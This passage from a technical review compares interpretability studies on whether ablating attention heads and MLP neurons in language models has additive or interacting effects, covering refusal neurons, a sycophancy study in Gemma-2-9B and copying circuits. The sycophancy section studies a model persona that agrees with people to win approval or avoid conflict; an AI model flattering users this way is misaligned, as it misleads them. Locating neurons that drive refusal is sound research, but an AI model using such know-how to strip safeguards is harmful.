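Bair and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with their own method, which fits only single effects to balanced masks. Each method chose five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and the comparison measured how much accuracy fell when those heads were set to zero:

| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | Fall on school mathematics (GSM8K) | Fall on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
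| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 points | 61.2 points |
| Single effects only | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 points | 61.2 points |
| Single effects only | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 points | 46.1 points |

So the simpler method did as well with fewer evaluations while searching the whole model. This is good evidence that a researcher can find damaging heads without modelling interactions, but it is a poor test of whether the heads interact.

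The 500 evaluations were a tenth of the original budget for 96 heads, and well below the 1,264 that the method's rule of thumb gives at its lowest setting. But restricting the search to layers 14 to 16 helped, because those layers contain the two heads that account for most of the effect on GSM8K, and any method that finds them will score well.

The near-tie is also less exact than it looks, because the three-seed average given earlier for the simpler method at 300 evaluations was 11 points higher than its result in this comparison.

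### Pairs of neurons that affect refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tested pairs of MLP neurons that influence whether a model refuses a harmful request. Their score is the average logit of words that typically begin a refusal, minus the average logit of words that begin a compliant answer. To find candidate neurons, they ran each prompt twice, once with letters swapped in a key word, and calculated

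importance = c × (change in the neuron's activation)

where c measures how strongly the neuron's output weights push towards the refusal words. They then took the 15 highest-ranked neurons in each of four models and ablated all 105 pairs by setting the neurons' output weights to zero. For each pair they measured the size of the interaction relative to the joint effect:

violation of additivity = |I(i,j)| / |Δ(i and j)|

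| Model | Average single effect (logits) | Violation, same layer | Violation, different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 6.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 91% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 148% | 74% |

Liu and colleagues treat the last two rows as noise because the single effects were too small to measure reliably. In one of the remaining two models, the neurons' effects were almost additive. In the other, interactions between layers averaged a quarter of the joint effect. The Qwen3-4B figures also exclude pairs in which neither neuron had an effect above 0.5 logits, and dividing by a large joint effect makes the violation of additivity look small.

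They argue that neurons in the same layer should be exactly additive, because ablating one does not change the activation of another. But later layers respond nonlinearly to the neurons' combined output, so the final score can still contain an interaction. In Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the 15 neurons were in the last layer, which is followed only by the final rescaling and the conversion to logits. This may partly explain the low same-layer figure, and neurons that share an earlier layer could interact more.

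In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested only pairs of neurons in different layers, on 16 prompts, with 184 pairs from the top 30 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs from the top 20 in Qwen3-4B. The largest interactions were between nearby late layers, such as layers 25 and 27 in Llama and 34 and 35 in Qwen. For each prompt, they added up the interactions and checked whether the total correlated with the amount that single-neuron effects left unexplained. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, so they described the interactions as noisy and kept the additive ranking.

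With 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The correlation also does not test whether adding pair terms would improve the ranking of neurons.

The same paper describes an apparently strong interaction in Qwen3.5-2B, on a task where the model should correct a user's false statement. Ablating one neuron in layer 23 stopped the correction on one of 16 prompts, ablating another in layer 18 stopped it on two, and ablating both stopped it on five. Liu and colleagues call the neurons cooperative, but counting changed answers can create this pattern even when the effects on the logits add. If the correct answer leads by 1.0 logit and each ablation lowers its lead by 0.6, the answer changes only when both neurons are ablated.

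### Eight directions in Qwen-2.5-7B

Erramilli's calibration experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, which pushed the model along eight directions instead of ablating heads or neurons, also compared the additive model of refusal with one that included every pair of directions. The test used 128 new combinations of the directions and 224 new prompts:

| Fitted model | Constants | Variation explained (R²) | Average error |
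|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20 | 0.9829 | 0.003790 |
| Additive plus all 28 pair terms | 48 | 0.9835 | 0.003801 |

Adding the pair terms made the average error 0.3% larger, with a 95% interval from 3.6% larger to 5.7% smaller. Erramilli had set 5% in advance as the smallest improvement worth having, so the experiment does not quite rule out a useful one. Erramilli decided to stop at the additive model for this set of interventions, but did not claim that the two models are equivalent.

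The interventions had small effects. The reported errors imply that the measured responses had a standard deviation of about 0.04. By comparison, the interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers in GPT-2 small was 1.83 logits.

### Pairs of heads in a sycophancy study

The largest model in which any of these studies ablated specific pairs is Gemma-2-9B-it, which has 672 heads. *Gotta Catch them all* gave the model social situations and a persona that agrees with people for one of three reasons: to keep a relationship warm, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. After ablating heads singly, mainly by setting them to zero, it tested six pairs on prompts with the first persona. The score was the KL divergence from the intact model:

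| Pair | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint effect ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9, L22H3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| L26H6, L22H9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 |
| L26H6, L22H3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 |
| L22H9, L18H5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| L22H10, L22H11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| L22H3, L18H5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

The paper calls the first three pairs synergistic and the other three redundant, on the grounds that the heads in a redundant pair compensate for each other. But redundancy would give a ratio above 1. A ratio below 1 fits better with one head depending on the other, or with the two heads pushing the output in opposite directions.

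None of the six ratios proves that there is an interaction at all. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in the logits. Suppose each ablation shifts the logits by the same amount x and the shifts add exactly:

- If they point the same way, the joint divergence is proportional to (2x)² = 4x², while the sum is 2x². The ratio is 2.
- If they are unrelated, the ratio is 1.
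- If they point in opposite directions, they cancel and the ratio is 0.

Heads with purely additive effects can therefore produce any ratio from 0 to 2, and all six pairs fall within that range. A logit difference would avoid this problem because it is additive whenever the shifts are.

Ablating whole groups gave similarly mixed results. The joint effect of the top six heads was 18% of the sum of their single effects, while that of the top ten was 96%. The effects of the ten heads were therefore nearly additive in total, even though those of the top six were far from additive. On prompts with the approval-seeking persona, the joint effect of the ten heads was 148% of the sum.

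### Groups of heads and distant layers

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) studied how models copy a sequence that occurred earlier in the prompt. Wang grouped heads by how well the directions one head writes match those another reads, then ablated one group by replacing its heads' outputs with their averages. In GPT-2 small, ablating a 30-head group removed 94.7% of the copying advantage, while ablating only the five known copying heads in that group removed 60.8%. Wang attributes the difference to redundancy, and reports that the group ablation replicated in larger models, up to Pythia-2.8B.

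An additive model could also explain the difference in GPT-2 small. If each of the other 25 heads contributed 1.4% of the copying advantage, they would supply the missing 34 points while appearing almost inactive individually. Ablating only those 25 together would help to separate the two explanations. Gupta and colleagues' measurements of self-repair, described earlier, are more direct evidence of compensation in models above a billion parameters. In the single AlphaMed-8B measurement, by contrast, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects.

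*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) tested heads and MLPs in different layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It used activation patching to find a circuit for each of five IOI prompts, then edited the weights so that chosen components could no longer write certain directions into the residual stream. Three of the five prompts had a measurable interaction between components in different layers. Some interaction is likely in any nonlinear network, so this result shows that components in different layers can interact, but not that an additive model would predict badly.

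Khemais also derives an exact formula for interactions across layers. In the notation used here, let t and u run from 0 (intact) to 1 (fully ablated) for two components, and let S(t,u) be the output score. Then

I = −∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (∂²S/∂t∂u) dt du

The mixed derivative measures how much ablating one component slightly further changes the effect of ablating the other. If it is zero at every combination of partial ablations, the two effects add exactly. The curvature methods described earlier evaluate this derivative only at the intact model, while the integral covers all of these combinations.

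### Why do the results disagree?

Studies on both sides of the disagreement used Llama-3.1-8B, so model size does not explain it. Several other differences help explain it, although no study has varied them one at a time.

Finding the heads whose ablation does the most damage only requires ranking a few large effects above the rest, while pruning a model requires identifying which heads can replace each other. This difference in goals alone could reconcile the results of Bair and colleagues with those of *ProxySPEX*, because interactions can be large enough to affect pruning without changing which two heads matter most for arithmetic.

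Moving both components only a fraction c of the way to full ablation shrinks the area of integration in the integral above to c² of its full size. If the mixed derivative is roughly constant, the interaction shrinks in proportion to c², while the single effects shrink only in proportion to c. An interaction half as large as the single effects under full ablation would be only about 5% of their size at a tenth of the distance. An additive model should therefore work best on Erramilli's small responses, which provide little evidence about what would happen if whole heads were removed.

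Masks that concentrate ablated heads in a few layers are much more likely to reveal interactions within a layer than masks that spread a similar number across the model, because they remove more pairs of heads that share a layer. A mask in *ProxySPEX* removed about 48 heads, close to the 51 in the largest masks that Bair and colleagues used on the same model, but the 48 came from only three layers. On average, such a mask removes about 360 same-layer pairs, while spreading 51 heads over all 32 layers removes about 39.

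A neuron usually changes the output less than a head does, so a pair of neurons should interact less. But even if effects are nearly additive for pairs, they may not be for larger groups, because small interactions can add up. In Qwen3-4B, the additivity violation of about 2% means that if ablating any single neuron had the same effect e, a typical pair interaction would be about 0.04e. Ablating 50 neurons involves 1,225 pairs. If all the interactions had the same sign, they would total 49e, almost as much as the 50e from single effects. With random signs, they would mostly cancel, leaving about 1.4e.

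Erramilli's eight directions are much coarser units. Each combines contributions from many heads and neurons, so interactions among those components can be included in the direction's single effect and never appear as a pair term.

Liu and colleagues tested only highly ranked neurons, and the sycophancy study chose its pairs from heads that had stood out individually. Both approaches can miss backup components. *ProxySPEX* included every head in its chosen layers and found that interactions were useful. Selection may have hidden interactions in the other two studies, but the masks in *ProxySPEX* were also much more disruptive, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of masking.

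The sycophancy study comes closest to isolating the influence of the task. When only the persona changed, the joint effect of the same ten heads went from 96% to 148% of the sum of their individual effects. The size of that change is hard to interpret because the study measured effects with KL divergence. The persona could have changed how the heads interact, or only whether their effects on the logits point in similar directions.

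The evidence for additive models is therefore strongest when the interventions are small or the aim is to find a few dominant heads, and it does not support assuming additivity when many components are removed together. A fair test would fit additive and pairwise models using the same language model, prompts and masks, with a logit difference as the score, and compare their predictions on new masks. Erramilli did this for 13 heads in GPT-2 small and found that including interactions clearly improved the predictions, but none of the studies reviewed here did it for ablated heads in a model with billions of parameters.

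### How many pairs have researchers covered?

Among the studies reviewed here, *ProxySPEX* covered the largest share of head pairs in a model above a billion parameters, at 2.6%. It estimated those interactions from masks instead of ablating each pair separately. The shares for exact pair ablations are far smaller:

| Study | Model | Pairs covered | All pairs of that kind | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
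| *ProxySPEX* | Llama-3.1-8B | 13,680 head pairs | 523,776 | 2.6% |
| *Gotta Catch them all* | Gemma-2-9B | 6 head pairs | 225,456 | 0.003% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 184 neuron pairs | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 7 in a billion |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 105 neuron pairs | 1.05 × 10¹¹ | 1 in a billion |

Bair and colleagues ablated groups of heads together in a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, but they fitted only the effects of individual heads and did not estimate interactions between pairs.

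Wang covered far more pairs by comparing weights instead of running ablations. If W is the matrix through which one component writes to the residual stream and R is the matrix through which a later one reads from it, their coupling is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction that one writes and the direction that the other reads. Calculating C for about 130 billion pairs in Pythia-6.9B took 11 minutes on one consumer GPU.

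High coupling between two components means that one could influence the other, so coupling could help researchers choose which pairs to ablate. However, it does not measure whether the two interact on a particular task. The method also leaves out pairs that cannot send information to each other, such as two heads in the same layer, where *ProxySPEX* found the largest growth in interactions.
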